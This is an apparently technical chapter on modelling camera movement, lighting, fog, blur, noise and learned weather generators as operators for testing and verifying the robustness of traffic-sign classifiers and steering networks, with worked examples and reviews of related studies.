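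The pixel takes its value from 189.1 right and 101.3 below.

A plain shift would be much easier to program, but it is less accurate near the side of the frame. The turn moves the centre by $1000\tan 5° \approx 87.5$ pixels, and shifting the whole picture by that amount would send our pixel to 187.5 right and 100 below, an error of about 2 pixels, which may not matter. For a pixel 500 to the right and 300 below, the correct position is about (614.4, 314.9) and the shift gives (587.5, 300), an error of 31 pixels. Signs tend to appear near the side of the frame just before the car passes them, which is also when they look largest, so the shift is least accurate for the largest signs.

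If the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide, this yaw also leaves the rightmost 105 columns of the new image without source pixels, because they cover part of the scene outside the original frame.

The formula breaks down at much larger angles, because its denominator reaches zero when $\tan\psi = f/u$. For a point 100 pixels right of the image center, this happens at 84.3 degrees. The new line of sight is then parallel to the original image plane, so the two never meet. Durand and colleagues found this critical angle between 72 and 90 degrees in their experiments, far outside the ranges they checked.

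### Where the flat-sign formula fails

When the camera moves through space, the operator again depends on a plane, which requires several assumptions, including that the object is flat. A stop sign is nearly flat unless it has been bent, but a traffic light has a hood over each lamp that hides more of the lamp as the camera moves to the side.

Even when the sign is flat, the homography is wrong for everything behind it. If the camera slides half a metre sideways, a sign 20 metres away moves 25 pixels and a tree 40 metres away moves 12.5, so the sign shifts relative to the tree. The homography moves both by 25, so a classifier whose crop includes some background gets a slightly impossible picture. Moving the camera can also bring an object, such as the post of another sign, in front of the sign, and no rearrangement of the original pixels can reproduce that.

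The lens must also be known. Wide-angle lenses bend straight lines, and the software must correct for this before applying $H$. An error in the assumed focal length $f$ affects most of the movements, but not roll, which is an exact rotation of the picture for any $f$.

The operator has two more limits because it only moves existing pixel values around. It can't add detail, so a distant sign enlarged to look close stays blurred where a real close-up would be sharp. It also can't reproduce changes in brightness. Road signs have a reflective coating that returns headlight beams towards the car, and how bright they look at night depends on the angle. It is therefore worth checking the operator against a few real photographs taken from measured positions before relying on it.

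### Rendering solid objects from a new pose

For a parked van or a pedestrian, the operator needs a description of the object's shape from which to create the new picture. The manipulation parameter is usually the same six numbers that describe a camera movement. Researchers use several kinds of shape description.

A mesh is a list of small triangles that form the object's surface, along with a picture to paint on them. The program applies the rotation and the shift to each triangle's corners, finds the nearest triangle along each pixel's line of sight, and colours the pixel from that triangle's part of the picture. This works when one part of the object hides another, but somebody has to build the mesh, and it may not match any real van.

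A point cloud is a list of measured positions and their colours, for example from a laser scanner. The program projects each point into the new view and keeps the nearest when several land on the same pixel. The points come from a real scene, but gaps appear between them when the camera gets close. Durand and colleagues mention the need for such a cloud as a limitation of earlier work on certifying robustness to camera movement.

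A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a small network trained on photographs of a single object or scene from known positions. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, meaning how strongly that point blocks light. To colour a pixel, the program samples points along its line of sight at spacings $\delta_i$ and adds up

$$\sum_i \exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big)\big(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\big)\,c_i .$$

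The first factor is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $i$, and the second is the share that point $i$ contributes. Because the colour depends on the viewing direction, a NeRF, unlike a homography, can reproduce highlights that move with the camera.

### What happens to classifiers when the viewpoint changes

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used meshes of 30 objects that a car might encounter, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. They tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To check that rendering itself did not cause errors, they first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views. The network labelled 83% of these images correctly, a higher accuracy than on real ImageNet photographs. When they placed the objects at random angles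 and positions, the network was right in 3.09% of poses for the median object.

That number is less alarming than it sounds, because the random poses included buses lying on their roofs and objects so far away that they covered few pixels. Nobody would specify a tolerated range that wide, and Alcorn and colleagues call classifying arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. Their test of small changes is more useful. They started from poses the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values of each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw, and a sideways movement of 2 pixels could be enough. Testing more values could only have lowered these figures.

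Two other ImageNet classifiers also misclassified more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained one of these, AlexNet, on the random poses, its error rate on the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects that it had not trained on, the rate was still 89.2%, so the network had learned what the training objects looked like from all sides but hardly anything about how rotation changes an object's appearance in general.

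In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) replaced the mesh with a NeRF, which let them work with real objects as well as synthetic ones. For their main experiment, they trained one NeRF for each of 100 digital objects. The camera could go all the way round an object, but they limited its other movements so that people could still recognise the object. They searched for a whole region of viewpoints that would fool the classifier, because a real camera can't be placed at one exact angle and a rendering flaw is unlikely to fool a classifier from many adjacent angles.

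ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified about 19% of the ordinary views and 54% of views from random viewpoints within the allowed ranges. At the center of the region the search found for each object, it misclassified 98 of the 100 objects when the images were rendered with the NeRF and 91 when they were rendered from the original 3D models. Flaws in the NeRF account for roughly that 7-point difference. The regions were also wide. Their yaw angles had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees, and the network still misclassified 89% of the images rendered from viewpoints within them.

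Dong and colleagues repeated this with eight real objects. They photographed each with a phone, ran the search, and then filmed the object from around the viewpoint it returned. The network misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange. Alcorn and colleagues had also found ball-shaped objects much easier to classify than the rest, presumably because a ball looks the same from every angle. In an outdoor test, ResNet-50 recognised a street sign with over 99% confidence but classified it as a "cinema" from a bad angle.

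They also published 10,000 of the rendered pictures as a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most had scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on the benchmark. Training against small pixel changes did not help much, which fits the earlier point that a norm ball is a poor model of camera movement. But the pictures were made to fool ResNet-50, so the scores don't measure how often a car would encounter such views.

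Later work tried to repair the weakness and to drop the need for many photographs. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, repeatedly searched for viewpoints that caused errors, trained classifiers on them, and report significant gains. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, start from a single photograph. Their program cuts out the object, estimates its 3D shape with one generative model, turns it, and blends it back into the background with another. On the worst poses it found, recognition performance fell by 65 to 80% for the vision-language models OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, and GPT-4o's performance on captions and questions fell by nearly half. Because the back of the object is an estimate, the classifier may be failing on a drawing error. To limit this, they trained another network on 120,000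 scored examples to penalise unnatural pictures. The operator is good for finding suspicious viewpoints, but its results are weak evidence about any particular object.

Newer models still do worse when the viewpoint changes, although the recent tests measure tasks other than classification, so their scores can't be compared directly with ViewFool's 50%. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) scored how well general-purpose vision models mark the right regions of an object as the viewing angle grows. Every model got steadily worse, with the biggest drops between 15 and 30 degrees. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), vision-language models had to judge how far a task had progressed, and most did substantially worse when the example and the new picture came from different viewpoints. Asking strong models such as GPT-5 to reason first helped only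 modestly.

Some failures in these studies occur because the image doesn't show enough to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates viewpoints that are rare in the training data from accidental ones, which hide an object's 3D shape. A person can still read a stop sign in a rare view, such as upside down, but not exactly edge-on, where it appears as a thin vertical line. More training may help with rare views, but the tolerated range of viewpoints has to exclude accidental ones.

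People don't recognise every odd pose at a glance either. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka (2024) found that people beat almost all the networks of the time, the exception being Gemini 1.5. But their lead disappeared when they saw the picture only briefly. Whether a person "can recognise" a tilted sign therefore depends partly on how long they have to look.

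### Which movements can be undone and combined

A set of operations is a group if doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations of a flat picture about a fixed point form a group. Rotating by 20 degrees and then by 30 is the same as rotating by 50, and rotating by −50 undoes it. Translations, uniform scalings about a fixed point, and shears along one axis each form a group too. All invertible affine matrices form a larger group, and all invertible homographies form a still larger one. In these larger groups the order matters, since shifting a picture and then rotating it about the centre gives a different result from rotating it first.

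Pure camera rotations are a group as well, because the inner factors cancel:

$$(KR_1K^{-1})(KR_2K^{-1}) = K(R_1R_2)K^{-1}.$$

Two 5-degree yaws combine into exactly one 10-degree yaw. Combining two movements past a flat sign requires new values of $n$ and $d$ for the second homography, because the first movement changes the sign's orientation and distance relative to the camera. Reusing the old values still gives a homography, but for a different movement.

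A tolerated range is usually not a group, because combining two changes within the range can produce one outside it. Two yaws of 10 degrees make 20, which is outside a range of 0 to 10. If a classifier had to keep its label under a 1-degree rotation of *every* possible image, then after 180 rotations it would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label. The requirement therefore has to apply only to given original photographs, not to the images made from them.

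On real pixels, the group laws hold only approximately. One reason is cropping. If a picture shifts 10 pixels left, its leftmost 10 columns are lost, and shifting it back doesn't restore them. Interpolation also introduces errors. Take a row of black pixels with a single white one of value 255. A shift of half a pixel to the right averages neighbours and turns the white pixel into two grey ones of 127.5. Shifting half a pixel back averages again and leaves about 64, 128 and 64, so the white spot is in the right place but blurred. The remedy is to multiply the matrices first and resample the original photograph once. A renderer also avoids this blurring, because it draws each view afresh from the 3D model.

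Engineers can design a network to ignore a group of operations, so that it doesn't have to learn to. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) did this for shifts. They first used wrap-around shifts, where whatever leaves one side of the picture comes back on the other. For shifts by fractions of a pixel, they used an interpolation based on the picture's frequencies, which avoids blurring. Under random half-pixel shifts, their network kept its label on 99.4% of test pictures, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was almost the same, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

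Such a guarantee can be narrow. An earlier design in the same comparison was perfectly consistent under wrap-around shifts of whole pixels, but only 94.0% consistent under half-pixel shifts. No camera produces wrap-around shifts, so Michaeli and Soudry also tested shifts made by moving a crop window across a larger picture and by ordinary bilinear interpolation. Their network was more robust than the others in both tests, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

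## Light, weather and scratches as operators

A homography moves pixel values without changing them. Most rows of the traffic-sign table instead list conditions, such as dusk, fog or a dirty lens, that change the sign's pixel values but not its position. Some of these changes have a one-line formula. Nobody has a good formula for falling snow, so researchers render it in a simulator or train a network to imitate it.

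### Brightness and contrast

Write $x[p]$ for the value of pixel $p$, divided by 255 so that it runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual operator for brightness and contrast is

$$T(x,(a,b))[p] = \operatorname{clip}\big(a\,x[p] + b\big),$$

where "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Changing $b$ makes the whole picture lighter or darker. Changing $a$ stretches or squeezes the differences between pixels, and setting $b=(1-a)\bar x$, with $\bar x$ the picture's mean value, keeps the overall brightness about the same. Nothing can reverse the clipping. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, white lettering at 0.95 and a cream background at 0.85 both become 1, and the lettering disappears.

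The factor $a$ multiplies stored pixel values, which are usually not proportional to the light level. Cameras usually store something close to the 2.2th root of the light they receive, which leaves more of the 256 levels for dark tones. Halving the light therefore multiplies a pixel value by $0.5^{1/2.2}\approx 0.73$, while setting $a=0.5$ simulates a drop to about 22% of the light. At dusk, automatic exposure lengthens the exposure time and amplifies the signal, so the photograph may come out as bright as at noon but with more blur and noise.

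### Blur and noise

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$T(x,k)[p] = \sum_q k[q]\,x[p-q], \qquad \sum_q k[q] = 1.$$

The table of weights $k$ is called the kernel. For an out-of-focus lens, the weights are equal inside a small disc, and the manipulation parameter is the disc's radius. For a camera that shakes sideways, the weights are equal along a short line, and the parameter is the line's length.

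Neither kernel describes the blur from a car driving forwards. In the earlier example, the car moves 30 centimetres while the shutter is open, so the image of a sign 20 metres away grows by a factor of $20/19.7$. A corner of the sign 300 pixels from the image centre smears over 4.6 pixels, while a point 50 pixels from the centre smears over less than one. Nearer objects also smear more than distant ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the scene's depth to render several views along the camera's path and combines them. It handles focus similarly, blurring each layer of depth by a different amount.

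For sensor noise, the textbook operator adds a random number to every pixel:

$$T(x,(\sigma,n))[p] = \operatorname{clip}\big(x[p] + \sigma\,n[p]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, and the program draws each $n[p]$ from a bell curve. (In a real sensor the spread also grows with brightness, because light arrives as individual photons.) Unlike an angle or a blur radius, $\sigma$ does not determine the changed image, which also depends on the draw $n$. Requiring the label to stay the same for *every* $n$ covers 3,072 independent numbers for a 32-by-32 color picture. The allowed changes then resemble a norm ball with no boundary, since a bell curve has no largest value. An engineer can cut the curve off at some value, or can require the label to hold with a stated probability over the draws. The second option is closer to how a sensor behaves, but it is a weaker requirement than "for every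 $\theta\in\Theta$". Raindrops and snowflakes cause the same difficulty, because a rainfall rate doesn't determine where each drop is.

### Scratches, dirt and branches

Anything that covers part of the picture can be written as a mask. Let $m[p]$ be the opacity of the covering at pixel $p$, from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid), and $c[p]$ its colour. Then

$$T(x,(m,c))[p] = (1-m[p])\,x[p] + m[p]\,c[p].$$

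Suppose a grey smear with $m=0.4$ and $c=0.5$ lies across white letters at 0.9 on a dark background at 0.2. The letters become $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.5=0.74$ and the background becomes 0.32, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.70 to 0.42. A scratch needs parameters only for the position, angle, width and opacity of a line.

A thin black line drawn on the photograph imitates a scratch on the sign well but a scratch on the lens poorly. The front of the lens is too close to be in focus, so a scratch there shows up as a wide, faint band, and the program should blur $m$ before applying it. A water drop is even harder to imitate because it bends the light and shows a small, displaced picture of the scene, so $c$ has to be computed from $x$.

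When the covering is a sticker designed to fool the classifier, $c$ can be anything. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) considers a 5-by-5-pixel patch on a 32-by-32 image of a sign, or 2.4% of the image. The patch has 784 possible positions and 75 free pixel values. The defence, PatchCleanser, applies two rounds of masks so that some mask will hide the patch wherever it is. This works only if the classifier can still recognise a sign with a mask over its central symbol. After training on masked signs, the best network could certify 60.0% of the test images, up from 4.8%.

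A guarantee against arbitrary stickers also covers mud of the same size and shape, since mud is one choice of $c$. But the guarantee is stronger than mud requires, and it is too strong for speed limit signs, because a mask that covers a patch on the first digit also hides the digit needed to read the limit.

### Which operator comes first

Let $S$ be the operator that draws a scratch and $H$ the one that turns the camera. If the scratch is on the sign, the right order is $H(S(x))$, which applies the scratch before turning the camera. If it is on the lens, the order is $S(H(x))$.

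Under the 5-degree yaw worked out earlier, a scratch on the sign that starts 189 pixels right of the image centre and 101 below it moves with the sign to 100 right and 100 below, and still crosses the same letter. If the scratch is on the lens instead, it stays where it was in the image and now covers a different part of the sign or misses it. As the car approaches, a lens scratch covers something different in each frame, whereas a scratch on the sign always hides the same part. A system that combines several frames can therefore recover more easily from a scratched lens, although the lens scratch affects every sign on the journey. If the classifier receives only a crop around the sign, the lens scratch moves about within the crop, and the classifier has to tolerate it at all those positions.

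The same reasoning fixes the order of the whole chain:

$$T = T_{\text{noise}}\circ T_{\text{exposure}}\circ T_{\text{lens dirt}}\circ T_{\text{motion blur}}\circ T_{\text{fog}}\circ T_{\text{viewpoint}}\circ T_{\text{sign damage}},$$

where the operator on the right acts first. Fog comes after the viewpoint because it depends on the distance from the new camera position. Motion blur comes before lens dirt because the dirt travels with the camera and doesn't smear. Noise comes near the end because it arises in the sensor. A program that added noise first and blurred afterwards would average the noise away: a blur over 9 pixels cuts it to a third, which gives a cleaner night picture than the camera can take.

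The chain also does not account for the noise, blur and haze already in the original photograph. Starting from pictures taken in good light at close range keeps this error small.

### Deriving the fog formula

Follow the light from a sign to the camera through a thin slice of foggy air of thickness $ds$. The droplets scatter a share $\beta\,ds$ of the light out of its path, where $\beta$ is the fog's attenuation coefficient. They also scatter daylight from all around into the path, which adds $\beta A\,ds$, with $A$ the brightness of the fog itself. The light $I$ on its way to the camera therefore changes by

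$$\frac{dI}{ds} = -\beta I + \beta A = -\beta\,(I-A).$$

The difference between $I$ and $A$ shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially. If $J$ is the light that leaves the sign and $d$ the distance to the camera, then $I-A=(J-A)e^{-\beta d}$, or

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the sign's light that reaches the camera, and fog supplies the rest of the light the camera records. $A$ is the light the camera records when pointed at fog with nothing behind it.

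Weather records list visibility, $V$, rather than $\beta$. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes visibility as the greatest distance at which $t$ is at least 0.05. Solving $e^{-\beta V}=0.05$ gives $\beta = 2.996/V$, so $t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$.

The ODD in the running example allows fog down to a visibility of 100 metres. For a sign 30 metres away, $t = 0.05^{0.3} = 0.407$, so the sign keeps about 41% of its contrast. In fog of brightness 200, lettering of brightness 230 becomes $230\times 0.407+200\times 0.593\approx 212$ and a background of 60 becomes 143, so the difference between them falls from 170 to 69. The sign would keep 17% of its contrast at 60 metres and 5% at 100 metres.

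How pale a sign looks depends only on the ratio $d/V$ of its distance to the visibility. A sign at 30 metres with a visibility of 100 metres looks as pale as one at 60 metres with a visibility of 200 metres, although the farther sign is half as wide in the picture. "Visibility of at least 100 metres" therefore defines a tolerated range for the classifier only if the specification also gives the distance at which the car has to read the sign.

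The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* calls this a strong assumption, but argues that the pictures are good substitutes for pictures of real fog if the map of $t$ is accurate. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) names another assumption, that $A$ is the same across the picture. This is reasonable on an overcast day but wrong at night, when headlights brighten the fog just in front of the car and every street lamp has a halo. The formula also describes amounts of light, so applying it directly to stored pixel values is the same mistake as with brightness.

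### Why fog needs depth

In a tight crop of a flat sign, every pixel shows a point at nearly the same distance from the camera, so a single $t$ is enough. Fog then reduces to the brightness and contrast operator with $a=t$ and $b=A(1-t)$.

In the full camera frame, the effect of fog varies with distance. With a visibility of 100 metres, trees behind the sign that are 300 metres from the camera keep about a hundredth of one percent of their contrast, so they become invisible. A uniform cut in contrast fades the sign and the trees equally, which real fog does not do. The fog in ImageNet-C also lays a cloud pattern over the picture without regard to distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* calculates $t$ separately for each pixel from a depth map. Most of its 20 corruptions need such a map, and some need a full 3D mesh.

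Depth maps of real photographs have holes and ragged edges. If a few pixels on the edge of a signpost are given the distance of the hill behind it, the formula turns them almost white, leaving a bright fringe that a classifier may react to. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* reduces this problem by using the object outlines supplied with its street photographs to make the depth change abruptly where an object ends. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids it by adding fog to computer-generated street scenes, which have complete depth maps. Based on a side-by-side comparison of pictures, the paper describes its fog as far more realistic than the earlier fog on photographs.

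### A fog formula that looked right

A foggy picture that looks right to people can still be wrong for the network that has to respond to it. Ghalan and colleagues ran into this problem in September 2026 with networks that steered a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks output a steering angle rather than a class, but the researchers still needed what a sign classifier needs, an operator that turns a clear picture into a foggy one.

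They began with the formula above and compared its pictures with CARLA's own rendered fog. In the road area the two matched fairly well, with $R^2=0.848$, meaning that the formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. A proof about the formula would therefore not have established how the network behaves on the rendered images.

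They also considered real photographs from ACDC, a collection that pairs each bad-weather picture with a clear one of the same place. But the two pictures come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic differ as well as the weather.

They settled on rendering each camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blending the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

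A single parameter, $s$, sets the strength of the condition. The image set is a straight line between two pictures, and at $s=1$ the network receives exactly the rendered condition. Cropping and shrinking are linear, so blending the network's small inputs gives the same result as blending the full frames and then cropping and shrinking them.

For each of the two roads, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on all four conditions. A simulated Tesla drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, with 0.67 metres to spare on either side of its lane. They converted this margin into a steering limit. An error of $\Delta$ radians that lasts for $T$ seconds moves a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ sideways by $v^2T^2\Delta/2L$. With $T=1.85$ seconds, a value they fitted on the highway, a steady error of 0.84 degrees uses up the margin. They then used bound propagation to compute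 guaranteed bounds on the average steering change along the road, for any strength between 0 and 1 at each camera position.

On the highway, the calculation matched the driving results every time. The network trained on clear conditions passed in fog but failed at night and in low sun, while the network trained on mixed conditions passed every test.

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network left its lane in all three conditions. At the full rendered strength, its calculated steering bias was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at that strength alone would have passed both. The bias was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at $s=0.41$ and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at $s=0.60$. An engineer who assumes that milder fog is easier, and so tests only the worst fog in the ODD, would miss such a case.

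Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left the road, but the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the limit. A local error on a tight bend, which an average over the whole road would hide, is a more likely explanation. Nobody has yet driven the car at 0.41 or 0.60. The low-sun figure is much harder to dismiss than the fog figure, which would fall back under the limit if $T$ were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

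The mixed-trained network produced the opposite disagreement on the arterial. It stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the method certified neither case. On a lap, CARLA applies one strength to the whole road, and no single strength pushed the network past its limit. The certificate also had to cover strengths that change from one camera position to the next. Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of such strengths that pushed the bias to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound method could have certified either case, however tight its proof. Whether these violations should count against the network depends on how likely such sequences are on a real road. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to form the one pattern that always pushes the steering the same way.

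Such a certificate is narrow because the calculation measures only how far a condition moves the steering from its clear-weather value, not how good that value was. The mixed-trained network was certified for low sun even though it strayed 2.19 feet from the lane centre, which to two decimals is the entire margin. It was not certified for night, when it strayed only 1.00 foot.

### What a blend gets wrong

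The images at the two ends of the line are as accurate as the renderer. The images in between are blends of those two, and how well they represent an intermediate condition depends on the condition.

For fog on a single flat sign, the blend is exact. If the foggy frame has transmission $t_1$, the fog formula gives

$$x(s) = J\,\big(1-s(1-t_1)\big) + A\,s(1-t_1),$$

which is the same formula with a transmission of $1-s(1-t_1)$. At different distances, however, the blend corresponds to different fogs. Take $s=0.5$ and a visibility of 100 metres in the foggy frame. At 30 metres the transmission is 0.70, which is what a visibility of 256 metres would give. At 100 metres it is 0.525, which corresponds to a visibility of 465 metres. The picture has thicker fog near the car than far away.

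Blending works less well for moving shadows. As the sun sinks, a pole's shadow sweeps across the road and grows longer. A halfway blend of a high-sun frame and a low-sun frame instead shows two faint shadows, one at each end position, and none in between. The value $s=0.60$ for low sun therefore doesn't correspond to any height of the sun, so a carmaker can't look up how often it occurs. Rendering several sun heights and blending only between neighbouring ones would reduce the error.

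### Operators learned from pictures

If there is no formula and no trustworthy renderer, a network can learn the operator from examples. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such an operator a model of natural variation, $G(x,\delta)$. For example, they collect one set of pictures without snow and another with snow; the two sets need not show the same signs. A network learns to split each picture into its content and a nuisance code $\delta$, a short list of numbers that describes everything else. It also learns to rebuild a picture from the two. Changing $\delta$ while keeping the content of a sunny picture then produces anything from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. In their experiments, $\delta$ has eight components between 0 and 1.

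They train $G$ so that its output resembles the snowy set as a whole. This alone doesn't ensure that each picture keeps its label. If stop signs and yield signs were equally common, $G$ could turn every stop sign into a snowy yield sign and every yield sign into a snowy stop sign and still meet the condition. Separating out the content is supposed to prevent this, but Robey and colleagues state that there is no guarantee that a learned model reflects natural conditions.

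Learned operators can be chained like any others. Robey and colleagues define $G(x,\delta)=G_1(G_2(x,\delta),\delta)$ and train classifiers on its output. On pictures of house numbers with both high brightness and low contrast, a combination absent from the training pictures, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%. Their printed formula gives both generators the same code, $\delta$. A requirement would need a separate code for each generator to cover all the combinations.

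*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of generator on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign pictures in 14 classes with bad conditions at five severities. In the heaviest snow, classifiers trained on generated snow reached about 76%, while those trained without it stayed below 70%. In the heaviest rain, training with the generator at severity 2 gave 70.2%, but training with it at severity 5 gave only 62.8%, which suggests that the generator's severity 5 does not faithfully copy the heaviest rain. The conditions in CURE-TSR were also added to the pictures afterwards, so the generator learns to imitate an artificial effect, and real rain may look different.

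Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use matched pairs instead, an original $x$ and a changed version $\tilde x$ of the same picture. Their generator $g$ takes $x$ and a code $z$, and the image set is

$$\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This is again a norm ball, but in the space of codes rather than pixels. They propose two checks on pictures that the generator has not seen. Some code within the ball should reproduce $\tilde x$ closely, and codes drawn at random should make pictures like $\tilde x$ reasonably likely. For lighting, they had a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lights, and the best code reproduced the real picture with an average error of 0.006. The camera stayed still while the lights changed, which gave pairs of pictures showing the same view under different lighting. A camera on a tripod facing a road sign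 all winter could supply pairs for fog too, though only for that sign.

Neither check catches a set that is too large. A set containing every possible image would pass the first check perfectly, and the second requires only that real changes be likely enough, so strange images can remain near the edge of the ball. A small pixel error is also weak evidence, as the CARLA fog showed, because a network may react to the remaining error. The radius $\varepsilon$ has no physical unit. For twelve common corruptions, Wong and Kolter chose radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 to contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes for their examples. One code covers fog, defocus and pixelation together, so "up to 3.9" can't be converted into metres of visibility.

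More recent generators make more realistic pictures. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture to match a text description. For each class and condition, they train a small addition $W'$ to the model's weights $W$, then generate pictures with $W+sW'$. Raising $s$ makes the snow or fog heavier. They leave the addition off during the early steps of generation, when the layout of the picture forms, so that the object mostly keeps its shape. Their benchmark has 14 conditions that can be adjusted this way, six of them for weather and airborne dust or smog.

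The method starts from a generated picture, so it can't test whether the label on a particular photograph holds. If $s$ is too high, the object may also turn into something else, and a classifier can then be counted as failing when it is right. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removed 88% of these cases but also 12% of the good pictures. A simpler filter, which compares the picture with the name of its class, removed 36% of the good pictures. Most of those were hard to classify, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were. Even after filtering, changing $s$ can alter more than the weather, because the model learned what "snow" means from captioned pictures. Dünkel and colleagues warn that one can't always blame a failure on the intended condition.

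Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real bad-weather photographs of ten kinds of object. A classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to $s=1.5$ and began to fall from 2.0, soonest in fog. It was higher throughout than its accuracy on the real photographs. They attribute this gap to other defects in the photographs, such as noise and small size, and show some evidence. Generated weather that is milder than real weather would produce the same gap.

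## Operators on the network's internal activations

A homography or a fog formula changes the image before it enters the network. Huang and colleagues also allow manipulations of the network's internal activations, where the unchanged image passes through the first few layers, the manipulation alters the activations there, and the remaining layers process the result. The image itself counts as layer 0, so changing pixel values is a special case.

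### Regions, manipulations and ladders

Let $\alpha$ be the vector of activations that a photograph $x$ produces in layer $k$. The user defines a region $\eta_k$ around $\alpha$, which is supposed to contain only activation vectors that a human observer would put in the same class as $x$. The network is safe for $x$ on this region if every vector in it produces the same output label. This condition is pointwise robustness applied at layer $k$.

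Such a region usually holds infinitely many vectors, so a program has to explore it in steps. A manipulation $\delta_k$ takes an activation vector of layer $k$ and returns another vector of the same layer. The two vectors are opposite corners of a box, or hyper-rectangle:

$$\prod_p \big[\min(\alpha(p),\delta_k(\alpha)(p)),\ \max(\alpha(p),\delta_k(\alpha)(p))\big],$$

where $p$ runs over the layer's units. If one unit goes from 1 to 2, another goes from 5 to 4 and the rest stay put, the box is a square with sides of length 1.

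A set of manipulations is *valid* at $\alpha$ if their boxes together surround $\alpha$. In two dimensions, four diagonal steps do this, but four steps along the axes don't because their boxes are only line segments.

A manipulation is *minimal* if no smaller step inside its box leads to a label different from the labels at both ends. The two ends may have different labels, but if they agree, every smaller step inside the box leads to that same label. Checking the ends is therefore enough to detect any class change in the box.

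To explore the region, the program applies a manipulation to $\alpha$, applies another to the result, and continues until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call such a sequence a ladder. The ladders have to stop at the region's boundary because enough small steps could turn any picture into any other. At each step, every valid manipulation starts a new branch, so the ladders form a tree, and their boxes together must cover the whole region. The network is safe with respect to the manipulations if the label stays the same along every ladder.

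### Why the steps have to be minimal

Theorem 1 states that if the whole region is safe, the network is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations, because a ladder only visits points in the region. Theorem 2 is the more useful converse. It states that if no ladder shows a class change *and the manipulations are minimal*, the whole region is safe. A finite search can then determine whether a region containing infinitely many vectors is safe.

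Suppose a step raises one unit's activation from 3 to 4, and the label is "stop" at both values but "speed limit 30" between 3.4 and 3.6. The step skips the values where the label is wrong, so the search correctly reports that the network is safe with respect to its manipulations, even though the region isn't safe.

Checking that a step is minimal requires knowing the labels inside its box, which is what the search was supposed to find out. This problem doesn't arise for pixels if each step changes a value by at most one level, because stored values are whole numbers and none lie in between. But a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values, each of which can go up, go down or stay the same, so there are more than $10^{1465}$ possible first steps. Huang and colleagues call such a search exhaustive but impractical. In a hidden layer, the activations are real numbers, so it isn't obvious what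 the smallest step would be.

### From one layer to the next

They address this by refining the steps from layer to layer. If the search finds no class change in layer $k-1$, it moves to layer $k$. The region in layer $k$, mapped back to layer $k-1$, must cover the region searched there, and a sequence of steps in layer $k$ must be able to reproduce each step in layer $k-1$. By a third theorem, when both conditions hold, safety with respect to the manipulations in layer $k$ implies safety with respect to those in layer $k-1$. The procedure ends when it finds a class change or reaches the output layer.

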